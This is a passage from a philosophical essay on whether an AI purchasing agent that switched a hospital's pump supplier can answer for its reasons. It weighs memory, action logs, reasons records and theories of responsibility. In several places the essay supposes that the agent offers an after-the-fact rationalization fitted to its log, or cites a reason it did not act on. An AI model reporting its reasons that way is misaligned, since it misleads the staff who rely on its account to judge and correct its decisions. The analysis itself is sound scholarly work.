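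Not knowing why it chose B over another supplier also limits what the agent can learn from its mistake. Shoemaker suggests that corporations can have something that works like regret, even if they feel nothing, because they can judge a past decision to have been poor and revise how they make such decisions. The purchasing agent can do this for the order of its two steps, which the log shows, but not for its choice of supplier. If it chose B for the price but resolves to distrust B's delivery dates, it won't correct the original fault.

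Accountability, at least in its 2011 form, depends less on the agent's reasons and more on whether the agent flouted a demand. If the hospital forbids cancelling first, the two times in the log prove that the agent broke the rule. But in the 2015 book, accountability concerns regard for other people, so proof of a breach isn't enough. An agent that cancelled at once because it feared that A's faulty pumps would reach patients showed them more regard than one that never thought of patients. Both would have left the same two entries, so the log doesn't prove that the agent disregarded anyone.

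Shoemaker thinks someone can be accountable without being answerable. His example, quoted by Talbert, is an adult with a mild intellectual disability who has hurt someone. It may be unfitting to criticise her poor moral judgement, but it can be entirely fitting to demand that she "feel what she has done", because she can do that without comparing reasons. The purchasing agent looks like the opposite case, since its job is to compare offers and it may feel nothing for a patient without a pump. It is more like the corporations in Shoemaker's 2019 article, which begins with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. People were furious with BP, which ran the rig, but could find nowhere to direct their anger. Shoemaker argues that to be angry at someone is to demand an emotional acknowledgement, which no company can give, so on his account companies are answerable but not accountable. If the agent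 has no feelings either, anger at it is no more use to staff than anger at BP was to the public, even when the breach is clear.

Smith thinks that accountability is answerability for breaking an obligation to someone else, so on her view an agent can't remain accountable once it stops being answerable. But she also denies that forgetting ends answerability, so she could still accept that the hospital may blame the agent for the breach, provided the agent's conduct reflected its own judgements. An agent that never judged anything would not be open to blame on her view, even if it could feel remorse.

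The hospital may care more about preventing another breach than about blame, and it can do that by taking away the agent's power to place orders. Shoemaker sets aside the $4.5 billion in fines that BP agreed to pay, because legal responsibility is quite different from the kind people hold one another to in ordinary life. Withdrawing the agent's ordering rights is more like a fine than resentment, and the hospital could justify it from the two times recorded in the log, without knowing why the agent chose B.

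## The view that reading a record is not knowing one's own reasons

Suppose the agent had kept a reasons record, and the entry for 09:14 listed B's promise of next-day delivery as the reason for the switch. The agent could read this out to the ward. A nurse could too, but nobody would think the nurse was answering for the switch. One line of thought in the philosophy of action implies that the agent is no better placed to answer for it than the nurse, because people know their own reasons in a way that reading can't replace.

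### Knowledge without observation

This line of thought goes back to Anscombe's *Intention*. She begins by noting that people usually know how their arms and legs are positioned without looking. Nothing shows them the position; they don't, for example, infer that a leg is bent from a tingle in the knee. Anscombe calls this knowledge, and not just an ability to say where one's limbs are, because people can get it wrong. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the example to Anscombe's teacher, Wittgenstein.

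Anscombe then claims that people also know their intentional actions without observation. O'Brien, in *Practical Understanding*, quotes her parody of the alternative, in which a person has to ask "what is this body bringing about?" and then notices that it is opening a window. People know their reasons without observation too. In Anscombe's special sense, "Why?" asks for a reason for acting, and someone who replies with evidence or a cause of what happened, even a mental cause, has not given one. The man pumping water can say at once, without studying his arms, that he is moving the lever to supply the house.

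Anscombe explains the difference with a formula from Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". An onlooker knows that a window is opening because it is opening. The person opening it knows because her idea of what she is doing guides what happens, and if she opens the wrong window, the mistake is in her performance. Anscombe still grants that someone directing a job relies on his senses and on reports throughout, and doesn't give the next order until he knows that the last one has been carried out. The purchasing agent acted similarly if it waited for the ordering system to confirm the cancellation before placing order 319. It needed a report to know that order 318 had been cancelled, but not to know its purpose in cancelling it.

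Whether language models ever know their reasons in this way is a separate question. The argument against records assumes that the agent knew its reasons this way at 09:14, and concerns what knowledge of them it has four days later.

### What Oedipus found out

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus curses the unknown murderer of King Laius, then questions witnesses until he learns that he is the murderer. Haase (2018), in *Knowing What I Have Done*, uses the play to distinguish two ways of knowing one's own deed. Oedipus learns by hearsay and inference, as any spectator could have, that he killed his father and married his mother. But he never had to investigate whether he had killed a man on the road or married a woman named Jocasta. He knew those things all along as his own actions, and the discovery horrifies him because it concerns them.

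Haase thinks that philosophers have neglected this second kind of knowledge. Many follow Anscombe in holding that people know without observation what they are doing, but assume that people know what they have done only by evidence. Haase objects with the example of someone who was making dinner and sees a finished meal on the table. He can't tell by looking that he made it, since it might be a gift or a stroke of luck. Knowing that he had been cooking doesn't help either, because he might have been interrupted. Haase also argues that nobody can know what they are doing without knowing some of what they have already done. A tree is falling, and not just about to fall, only if it has already fallen some of the way. Likewise, the purchasing agent was in the middle of replacing an order at 09:15 only if it had already cancelled one.

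In *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, Marcus accepts this point and takes from Haase the example of a man who knows that a spatula is in the drawer because he put it there. The man doesn't recall somebody putting it away and then work out that it was him. Marcus contrasts him with someone who sees a person in a mirror tracking mud into a restaurant and only then recognises himself.

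The purchasing agent is in the same position as the man at the mirror. It reads that an account cancelled order 318, and it recognises the account as its own. It has no memory of the cancellation, so it is worse off than Oedipus, who could connect what the witnesses told him with a fight he remembered.

From these claims one can construct an argument against answering from records:

1. To answer for an action is to express one's own knowledge of the reasons for which one did it.
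2. A person has this knowledge through acting for those reasons, and keeps it afterwards by remembering.
3. An agent that remembers nothing and reads a record learns its reasons from evidence, as any other reader would.
4. Knowledge that any reader could get from the same evidence is a spectator's knowledge.
5. So an agent that gives its reasons from a record reports on the agent that acted, and does not answer as that agent.

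The conclusion applies to accurate and detailed records as much as to poor ones. It is compatible with Smith's view that the ward may properly ask for the agent's reasons, but it implies that the agent cannot meet this demand by reading a record.

### "Why did you?" instead of "Why are you?"

The philosopher Richard Moran gives some support to the first premise. When someone asks a woman why she is betting on a horse, she talks about the horse. An observer can explain her bet by citing her belief that the horse will win, whether or not the belief is true. She can't treat her belief this way, because merely holding it gives her no reason to bet. Moran concludes that people normally say why they are doing something by considering what favours doing it, not by looking for causes in themselves. Others accept her word because her view of the reasons determines what she does. If she had to infer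 her reason from her own behaviour, she would lose this authority, even if she inferred it accurately.

The method is unreliable for past-tense questions. After the horse has lost, the woman may find nothing that favours the bet, though she certainly had a reason for it. The purchasing agent could make the opposite mistake and cite the recall of A's pumps, which favours the switch but was not the reason for it. Moran himself allows that people may relate to their past beliefs much as an outside interpreter does. Teichman leaves the past-tense "Why?" out of his account of Anscombe because it also involves memory.

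One might try to avoid the difficulty by denying that there is a fact about the past for the agent to get wrong. On this proposal, what someone believed or intended depends on what they are later inclined to say about it. The agent's sincere reply today would be true because the agent gave it, and the ward would have nothing to check. Some interpreters find the idea in Wittgenstein, who described people's statements about their past attitudes as a kind of "response". Child (2006), in *Memory, expression, and past-tense self-knowledge*, argues that Wittgenstein gives no reason to accept it, and defends realism about past attitudes. On the realist view, whether the agent had a certain reason at 09:14 doesn't depend on what it says now.

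According to Marcus, people can still speak about their past reasons from the inside, because memory preserves how they know something as well as what they know. Someone who says that the house on the corner is purple because he saw it this morning still knows its colour by sight after he has stopped looking. Marcus says the same about actions. Someone crossing a street regards crossing it as the thing to do. Later he remembers it as what was then the thing to do, along with his aim and the steps he took to reach it, without being moved to cross again. The woman at the races can remember the horse's form as having favoured her bet, even if she now thinks she misjudged it.

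When the question is about a past action, the case against records depends heavily on memory. An agent without memory can answer only by considering what favours the switch now or by looking for evidence of what it thought then. One reply to the argument is that people are not much better off.

### Does anyone have privileged knowledge of their own past?

Harrelson (2016), in *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge*, denies that people have any privilege over others in knowing their own past. He draws on two sceptical arguments. The first, from Galen Strawson, is that people change their memories by recalling and retelling them. Someone who has told a story many times no longer knows which details she noticed at the time and which she added later.

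Harrelson's second argument starts from psychologists' finding that people's ideas about themselves affect what they recall. A woman who thinks of herself as independent, for example, more readily remembers the times she turned men down or earned her own money. Her memories are then not good evidence that she is independent, because her belief helped to select them. She can't exempt herself just because she notices no such bias. Harrelson infers that people come to know their past mainly by telling stories that others can correct. For example, a law student thinks of himself as a self-made man until somebody reminds him that his family has produced three generations of lawyers.

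Bernecker (2025), in *Remembering Memory*, reaches a similar result from the theory of self-knowledge. He starts from an account on which people have special authority about what they are thinking because the thought "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought it is about, and so makes itself true. This works only while the two thoughts occur together, so it doesn't cover yesterday's thoughts. Memories also have no reliable mark that distinguishes them from imaginings. A true memory can feel unfamiliar and an invented one familiar, and nobody can tell by reflection alone which they have.

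If this is right, people who answer from memory also lack the secure first-person knowledge the argument seems to demand. They give an account of what happened, which others may check against emails, receipts and other people's recollections. It would be odd to disqualify the purchasing agent for relying on the same things.

The reply works against anyone who thinks remembered reasons are beyond challenge, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Anscombe counted knowledge without observation as knowledge because people can be wrong about it. Memory could therefore differ from reading as a way of knowing one's reasons and still be unreliable. Harrelson concedes that people may have a kind of privileged access to their past, since nobody else was there in the same way. He objects only to trusting that access without corroboration.

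His best examples also concern matters that nobody could have known at the time. A woman can say "I met my best friend at the playground" only after years of friendship, and she can be right even if she has forgotten most of that day. Motivating reasons are different. If the agent cancelled the order because B promised next-day delivery, it could have said so at 09:14, and nothing that happened later could have made that its reason.

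Harrelson's view still has a consequence for the ward. A human buyer who remembers why she changed suppliers should check her memory against the log, because she may have embellished it since. The purchasing agent has the log but no memory of its own to check. If it composes an explanation to fit the log, the fit is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

### Otto's notebook

The other reply is that the agent does remember, and that its log is its memory. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers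 think that Otto also believed it before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her, and they see no reason why a belief has to be inside the skull.

One objection is that Otto has to read the address, whereas Inga just remembers it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this assumes what is in dispute. If Otto and his notebook make up a single system, then information passing from the page to his brain is more like information moving within a brain than like a message from outside. They add that the robot in *The Terminator* seems to see its memories displayed in front of it, and that these are still its memories. If Clark and Chalmers are right, an agent can remember something by reading it, so the third premise of the argument is false.

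They don't say this about every written record. Four features make Otto's case clear:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

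The purchasing agent could have the first feature if its harness searched the log before every purchase and every reply about one. If it opened the log only because the ward complained, it would be more like a tourist who looks something up once in a guidebook, and Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to call that belief. An agent that sometimes explained its orders without checking the log would be even less like Otto, who looks addresses up rather than guessing them.

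How easily the agent can get at its entries depends on how it searches. Clark and Chalmers allow for a slow connection. Inga's friend Lucy has only a poor link between her memory and the rest of her mind, but in their view she still knows where the museum is. They would hesitate if she had to struggle for the information with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist to bring it out. An agent that can find order 318 by its number among 2,000 others is in Lucy's position. If its search often returns the wrong pump order, or an engineer has to fetch the log from an archive, the agent is closer to the cases where they would hesitate.

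The hospital may not want the agent to have the third feature. An agent that took every entry in its log at face value, as Otto does with his notebook, would also accept entries that a careless colleague or an intruder had changed. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook. The mere possibility of tampering doesn't trouble them, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. But a hospital that knows about the risk would want its agent to check entries against the suppliers' confirmations before relying on them. The more carefully the agent does this, the more it treats the log as someone else's testimony rather than its own memory.

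The two-line log clearly lacks the fourth feature. Software wrote its entries when the tool calls went through; the agent did not record them after judging them true. A record of reasons that the agent wrote itself comes closer to having this feature, although it is unclear what "consciously" would require of a language model. Clark and Chalmers don't insist on the feature, so a log without it might still qualify.

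A well-designed agent could therefore count as remembering what is in its log. But Otto remembers only what he wrote down. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is just like Otto, except that he once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, and they conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent believes that it cancelled order 318 at 09:14 and placed order 319 a minute later. It has no belief about why it did so, because the log records only its actions.

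A person can be in this state while acting. In a case that O'Brien adapts from other philosophers, Anna walks to the fridge, starts to open the door, and realises that she has forgotten what she came for. She knows she is opening the fridge, but she can't say why she is there or tell whether to look for milk or check the faulty door seal. O'Brien thinks Anna's knowledge of what she is doing is, at best, a borderline case of the knowledge people normally have of their actions.

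Even "memory of deeds" may be too generous a description. Suppose the hospital runs two purchasing agents that share one log, consult it constantly, search it easily and trust what they find. By the first three conditions, each would remember the other's orders as well as its own. That is fine if remembering means retaining a fact, like the museum's address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this semantic memory and distinguishes it from episodic memory, which concerns the events of one's own past. But the second agent can't remember cancelling order 318, because it didn't cancel it. Labelling each entry with the name of the agent responsible would prevent confusion, but each agent would then learn from a label which deeds were its own. Clark and Chalmers's conditions are for having a belief, and someone who says "I put it there" about the spatula has more than a belief.

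### Is a note of one's reasons memory or testimony?

A reasons record avoids Twin Otto's problem because it contains the reason. This leaves open what the agent gains by reading the record.

Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* provides the best case for comparison. A detective studies his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without recalling the clues as he speaks. Barnett argues that the detective's belief still rests on the clues, so if they were poor evidence, the belief is unjustified. The chief hasn't seen the clues, so his belief rests on his grounds for thinking the detective reliable. Years later, when the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he finds his long-lost diary and reads that it was Plum. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the chief's position.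 He first learns that he once wrote this, and whether he should believe it depends on his grounds for trusting the person who wrote it.

Barnett rejects the proposal that the detective's diary should count as memory because he wrote it himself and is to blame for any badly founded conclusion in it. He imagines someone who once wrote down two conclusions, one reached for good reasons and the other for bad ones, and who now reads both without reading the reasons. Although he wrote both himself, he has no more grounds for believing one than the other, and it would be irrational to accept one and doubt the other.

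Clark and Chalmers need not disagree about the detective, because he lost his diary for years and so neither used it constantly nor had easy access to it. Most agents' records lie between that diary and Otto's notebook. A purchasing agent that first reads a note about order 318 four days later, when replying to a complaint, is closer to the detective. It should treat the note as testimony from an earlier session.

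This affects what the agent can honestly say. If it remembered its reason, it could tell the ward "I switched because B promised delivery the next day." If it has just the note, it can say only "I wrote at the time that I was switching because B promised delivery the next day." The ward can judge that note as well as the agent can, and both have to ask how far to trust an agent's notes about itself.

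An agent that learns its reason from the note, as a spectator would, can still answer for what it did. The note bears only on the first of Scanlon's three questions, why the agent acted as it did. To say whether it still endorses that reason and can defend it, the agent has to do what Moran describes and consider what favours the act. It might decide that next-day delivery was a good reason to try B, but not a good enough reason to cancel A's order first, and change how it places orders. A nurse who read the note could reach the same verdict, but she couldn't disavow the switch. The first premise of the argument is therefore too strong.

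A defender of the argument could compare the agent to a new minister who inherits a policy. She can read her predecessor's memo and defend or drop the policy, but she doesn't answer for having adopted it. The comparison is fair if the hospital has replaced the model since the switch. If it hasn't, the agent that reads the note has the same weights, and so the same general habits of judgement, as the one that wrote it. Unlike the minister, when the agent finds fault with the reason, it is criticising a way of deciding that is still its own and could lead it to make the same mistake again.

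Treating the note as testimony also limits how far the agent's answer can go. O'Brien points out that people who ask "Why?" expect answers to further questions. A woman picking up her car keys says she is driving to the store. Her friend asks why she doesn't walk, and she replies that she has hurt her foot. He asks whether she could do without milk, and she says she needs it for breakfast. O'Brien infers that people normally understand how the parts of their actions fit together, which is more than knowing a single fact about them. She contrasts this with a child whose parent has told him that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child knows why the house burned down, but he can't tell whether the colour of the wires mattered.

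An agent with only a one-line note is in the child's position about its own decision. It can report that B's promise was the reason, but it can't say whether it would have switched for delivery in two days, or whether it thought of asking A to match the date. It can work out answers now, but it shouldn't present them as what it thought then. It might learn more by rereading everything it took in and produced that morning. That depends on how well models keep track of their earlier intentions, which is a question for experiments.

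Keeping the evidence along with the note would make it possible to judge the matter again. If the detective's diary also contained his clues, he could go through them and decide whether Plum was guilty, even with no memory of the case. But the ward's question is like asking the detective what convinced him, and from the clues alone he can tell only what might have convinced him.

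## The view that only people can answer for what a machine did

Many philosophers who write about AI think a language model can't answer for anything. If they are right, better notes or a fuller transcript won't help the purchasing agent answer for what it did, and the ward should take its question about order 318 to a person, such as the manager who let the agent place and cancel orders.

### The testimony gap

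Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Many worry that this leaves a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that anyone who denies that machines are responsible should also deny that machines can tell us anything.

They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Someone who claims that a wire is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and defend the claim if challenged. The commitment extends to action. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what follows from the words, and so can't really mean them. The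 argument then runs:

1. Asserting a claim, or giving a reason, is an act that only someone responsible for it can perform.
2. Machines are not responsible for what they do.
3. So machines don't assert claims or give reasons, and their outputs alone give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

Brandom compares a person who says "That is red" with a parrot trained to squawk the same words at red things. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell. But the parrot hasn't told us so, and we can't ask it to back the claim up. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk. They can serve as justifications when a person vouches for them and so takes on the duty to defend them.

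On this view, the purchasing agent would not have answered the ward even if it had perfect memory and said "I switched because B promised delivery the next day". The case against reading a record, by contrast, did not rule out that an agent that remembered could answer.

Sparrow and Flenady think machines aren't responsible because we tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces and voices, and it is unclear what it would mean for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse or suffer punishment. They say their argument doesn't depend on this explanation and would work with any other ground for denying responsibility.

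One of their supporting remarks no longer holds. They observed that ChatGPT could say that a red thing isn't green but couldn't stop at a red light, so its grasp of "red" didn't extend to action. But a purchasing agent that concludes A is too slow and then cancels A's order acts on what it has written. Whether it is responsible for doing so is still disputed.

### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) gives a more technical argument for the same conclusion. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and that bearing commitments requires two things that language models lack.

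One is intrinsic intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something for the thinker, not just for an observer. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the display is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. The other is the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. Someone who breaks a promise can recognise the failure and either own the promise or repudiate it. Keshet thinks a language model has no point of view from which to do either.

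The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. If the hospital reran the morning of the switch, the agent might keep A's order. Keshet argues that this variation doesn't amount to choosing between suppliers, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an outcome. He says the same of models that reason in writing before they act. They may generate several lines of argument and select one by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, but they don't recognise any of them as a reason.

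He is right about randomness, but that point barely supports his conclusion. If the harness always took the most probable token, the agent would do the same thing on every run, and he would still deny that it chose. His case rests on the claim that models follow statistical patterns instead of reasons, which he supports by describing how they learn to predict the next token of human text. That description is incomplete for current agents, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. An agent trained this way on purchasing tasks might come to favour early delivery because it worked, and not only because people write about it favourably.

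This doesn't show that the agent has reasons of its own, but describing it in terms of tokens doesn't rule them out, since a human buyer's decision could be described entirely in terms of neurons. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs a further argument that this mechanism lacks it. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues take the opposite view in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They start from the fact that people use AI systems because the systems work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain an output by the system's own practical reasons.

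### Does responsibility have to come first?

The word "responsible" weakens the argument for a testimony gap. Sparrow and Flenady's explanation concerns remorse and punishment, which belong to accountability. Something that can't feel remorse might still be open to requests for its reasons, as Shoemaker thinks companies are. If "responsible" means answerable instead, the argument says that machines can't give reasons because nobody can properly ask them for any, which is the point in dispute.

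A defender could say that companies are a bad comparison, because a company speaks through people who stand behind its statements. There is also a reason to connect assertion with blame. People trust each other's claims partly because anyone who makes careless ones risks criticism, exclusion from later discussions and, in some professions, formal punishment. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) make exposure to such risks part of their definition of assertion. They argue that an entity can assert something only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

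The hospital can withdraw the agent's ordering rights, but it can also throw away a faulty gauge, and nobody would call that a sanction. If a sanction has to matter to whoever receives it, the defender can answer the charge of circularity, but the case then depends on what, if anything, matters to a language model. Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI to make assertions on their behalf. The agent's message to the ward might then be the hospital's answer, which someone at the hospital would have to vouch for.

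Everyday intuition is a poor guide here, because until recently only people could argue for their actions. A forum post, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, observes that nobody had needed to ask whether the ability to reason and the capacity to bear responsibility could exist separately.

Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, keeps answerability but drops accountability. He divides answerability into a subjective dimension, the actor's reasons and justifications, and an objective one, whether others can understand the explanation and whether it is morally good. He argues that people in care may be entitled to demand explanations from a robot, and that it makes sense to treat the robot as answerable even though it isn't a moral agent in the way humans are. He concedes that current systems only minimally meet the sincerity requirement.

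The recall of A's pumps does well on the objective dimension as an explanation of the switch, but it fails on the subjective dimension if it played no part in the decision. The ward can't tell whether it did by examining the explanation.

A more ambitious reply is to accept Brandom's theory and use it to argue against the conclusion. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system can take part in the game of giving and asking for reasons if it is able to play it, however complex its network is. Suppose the agent tells the ward that A was too slow, and a nurse points out that A had offered the same date. The agent withdraws the claim, restores A's order and compares dates more carefully from then on. It has given a reason, responded to a challenge and revised its claim, and it is hard to say what more a human buyer would have to do to take part.

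*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) adds a point based on Brandom's theory, in which speakers keep score of what they and others are committed to. It argues that people assess language models' sentences in this way, but the models keep no score themselves. This is a fair description of an agent that loses everything when its session ends. It may withdraw its claim about A on Monday and repeat it on Tuesday, because nothing in Tuesday's context shows the withdrawal. A record of what it has asserted and withdrawn would at least let it take those commitments into account.

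### What evidence could show

Some of this can be tested. Keshet says that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A researcher could put both statements into one context, see whether the model gives one up, and then check whether its later advice changes. Muhammad tried something similar with a language model, stipulating a finding that clashed with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly treat the withdrawal as its own. One small test of one model is weak evidence, but it does address the relevant question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes a quantitative approach, with a measure based on the idea that whoever asserts something may not deny what follows from it. For example,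 someone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't then deny that Paris is in France.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a behavioural test for commitment. On this proposal, a system is committed to a norm if, when its limits change, it adapts how it does the task so that it still does as well as those limits allow. For example, the hospital could halve the amount of text the agent can read for each order. An agent committed to keeping wards supplied might then skip the price comparison but still check stock before cancelling anything. The limits at which it stopped adapting in this way would indicate how strong the commitment was.

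No result of this kind would persuade someone who thinks behaviour is irrelevant. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Sparrow and Flenady say that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine really feels something. Tests can't settle whether answering requires feeling or intrinsic intentionality, because that is a conceptual question. They can still show whether a given agent stands by what it says, which is enough for anyone who agrees with Marchettoni.

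### Records for the people who answer

If only people can answer for what a machine did, a record serves to help them do it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains why so many people might have to answer. He adopts Smith's definition of answerability but gives a new sufficient condition for it. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault.

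Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, since the accident reflects no judgement of his. Kiener disagrees. He accepts that the driver was not at fault, but argues that if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family, who are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took. Answering does not have to mean giving a detailed explanation. When everyone already knows that the driver wasn't at fault, he can say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

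With AI, many people can meet the condition at once. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when fog seems to clear, while Dan, its owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, yet Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. In practice, nobody can question everyone involved, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. That injustice disappears if someone volunteers to answer.

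Those answerable for the missing pumps might include the manager, the engineer who put B at the top of the supplier list and whoever at B promised a delivery it couldn't make. An action log can help to narrow down who is answerable. Suppose a stock-control program would have cancelled order 318 at noon if the agent hadn't already done so. By Kiener's reasoning, the person who wrote that program isn't answerable for the cancellation, because the program was only a backup that never operated, as the log entry for 09:14 is enough to show.

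The log helps the manager much less with her own answer. She can say why she let the agent cancel orders without approval, because she made that decision and remembers it. But the ward also wants to know why the hospital dropped A. Saying "the agent did it" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the switch. She also can't claim bad luck, as the driver can, until she knows whether the agent bought carelessly.

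She also has to decide what to do next. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes someone in a similar position. Herbert, a personnel manager, puts an applicant called April among his top three, but his company's software leaves her out. The software may be biased against Black women, or it may be using data showing that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision would be arbitrary whether he followed the recommendation or overruled it. If he follows it, he knows that he is rejecting April, but not whether he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues argue that he can't be directly responsible for something he is in no position to know he is doing.

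He needs the software's reasons, in the functional sense of the information that led to its recommendation. With these he can see whether he and the software disagree about the facts or about what the facts count for. It would help him less to learn only that the software would have chosen April if some fact about her had been different, because he still wouldn't know whether it had treated that fact as a reason against her or as cancelling a reason in her favour.

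The hospital manager would like to go back to A. If the agent cancelled because of the recall, going back could put faulty pumps on the ward. If it relied on B's promise, B has broken it and A may be the better choice. If it switched to save money, she may accept its figures and still think having pumps on the ward matters more than the savings. The two log entries fit all three possibilities. A record she reads four days later can guide this decision, but to make her directly responsible for the original switch, the hospital would have had to show her the agent's reasons and ask for her approval before 09:14.

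She might instead rely on the agent's track record. Sparrow and Flenady allow a person to vouch for a machine that has proved reliable, without a full explanation of how it works. Baum and colleagues agree that this sometimes helps, but say it doesn't when the person and the system have equally good records, or when nobody can easily tell whether past choices were right. A good track record would also explain only why she trusted the agent, not why it cancelled this order.

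Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects that the available methods for explaining AI outputs reveal causes, not a system's reasons, and that calling them reasons may lead people to rely on them too much. Even if Graff is right, the manager may still need to know whether B's promise, the recall or the order of the supplier list caused the cancellation. But if B's promise caused it, she should not assume from this that the agent weighed the promise against anything.

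She also can't treat the agent's note as a colleague's word. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, "because B promises delivery tomorrow" is more like an instrument reading, and not testimony from an earlier session. She can use it only if someone has checked that the agent's notes change when the causes of its choices change. For example, she would want to know whether the agent still cancels A's order when B's offer contains no delivery date, and what it then writes down.

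## Can the reason be worked out from what was done?

Historians and detectives work out people's motives from what they did, and the hospital could try this with the purchasing agent. Its staff know that the agent cancelled order 318 and bought from B, and they can find out what reasons there were for doing so. But an agent can have a good reason for an action and still not act for that reason.

### Having a reason and acting for it

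Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) treats a reason for an action as a favourable attitude paired with a belief. The purchasing agent might want pumps on the ward by tomorrow and believe that ordering from B will get them there. In a passage quoted by Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson observes that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without acting for that reason. Suppose the agent also wanted to save money and knew that B was cheaper. Either reason would make the switch to B sensible, so we can't tell which one the agent acted on just from knowing that it had both.

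Davidson thought the reasons people act for are the ones that cause them to act. His main argument was that nobody had another way to make sense of the "because" in "she did it because she wanted to save money". Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, replies that several philosophers have since found one, though he defends the causal view on other grounds. The hospital doesn't need to take sides, because a theory of what "because" means doesn't provide a way to find out which reason an agent acted on. Hutto (1999) makes this complaint about Davidson's theory in *A cause for concern*.

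Finding that a reason caused the action wouldn't quite settle the matter either. Davidson later imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused what happened, but he didn't let go intentionally. Similarly, suppose the purchasing agent opens a notice recalling A's pumps, and the notice is so long that the harness makes room by dropping some older instructions, including "keep A's order open". The agent then cancels the order because it can no longer read that instruction. Opening the notice caused the cancellation, but the fault in the pumps wasn't the agent's reason for cancelling.

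People seldom have to sort through such possibilities in their own case. Davidson agreed with Anscombe that they usually know their reasons without evidence, but Speaks points out that Davidson never explained how anyone could know about a cause that way. Whatever the explanation, it doesn't help the purchasing agent, which has to rely on evidence.

### Two runs with the same log

Vispute and Kadam argue that stored evidence will often be insufficient to work out an agent's reasons. They imagine their fault-finding agent investigating the same failed database connections twice. In one run it checks the listener because it is working down the infrastructure layer by layer. In the other it checks the listener because it noticed "TNS" in the error message. Both runs make the same tool call and leave the same stored state. The example is invented, but the possibility of such a pair is enough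 to show that a log of actions doesn't determine the reasons behind them.

They claim only that nobody can, in general, faithfully rebuild the reasons afterwards in a standard form that allows comparison across runs, not that recovering them is logically impossible. They even assume that the store holds the full text of every response the model gave, where a reader might find the reason. They give three grounds for their claim: the model may never have stated its reason, the reason it stated may be a rationalization, and it will word the same reason differently from one run to the next. Differences in wording matter to a company that wants to count reasons across a thousand investigations, but hardly to the ward, which is asking about a single order and would be content with a clumsily worded answer.

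The pair of runs is also a better argument against action logs than against fuller records. An agent that is working through a plan will often have written the plan down. In the main example that Vispute and Kadam use, the agent begins by listing its checks in order: name lookup, listeners, network, recent changes. If one run's text contained such a list and the other's didn't, a reader could tell the runs apart. (Whether an agent acts on the reasons it writes down beforehand is a separate question.)

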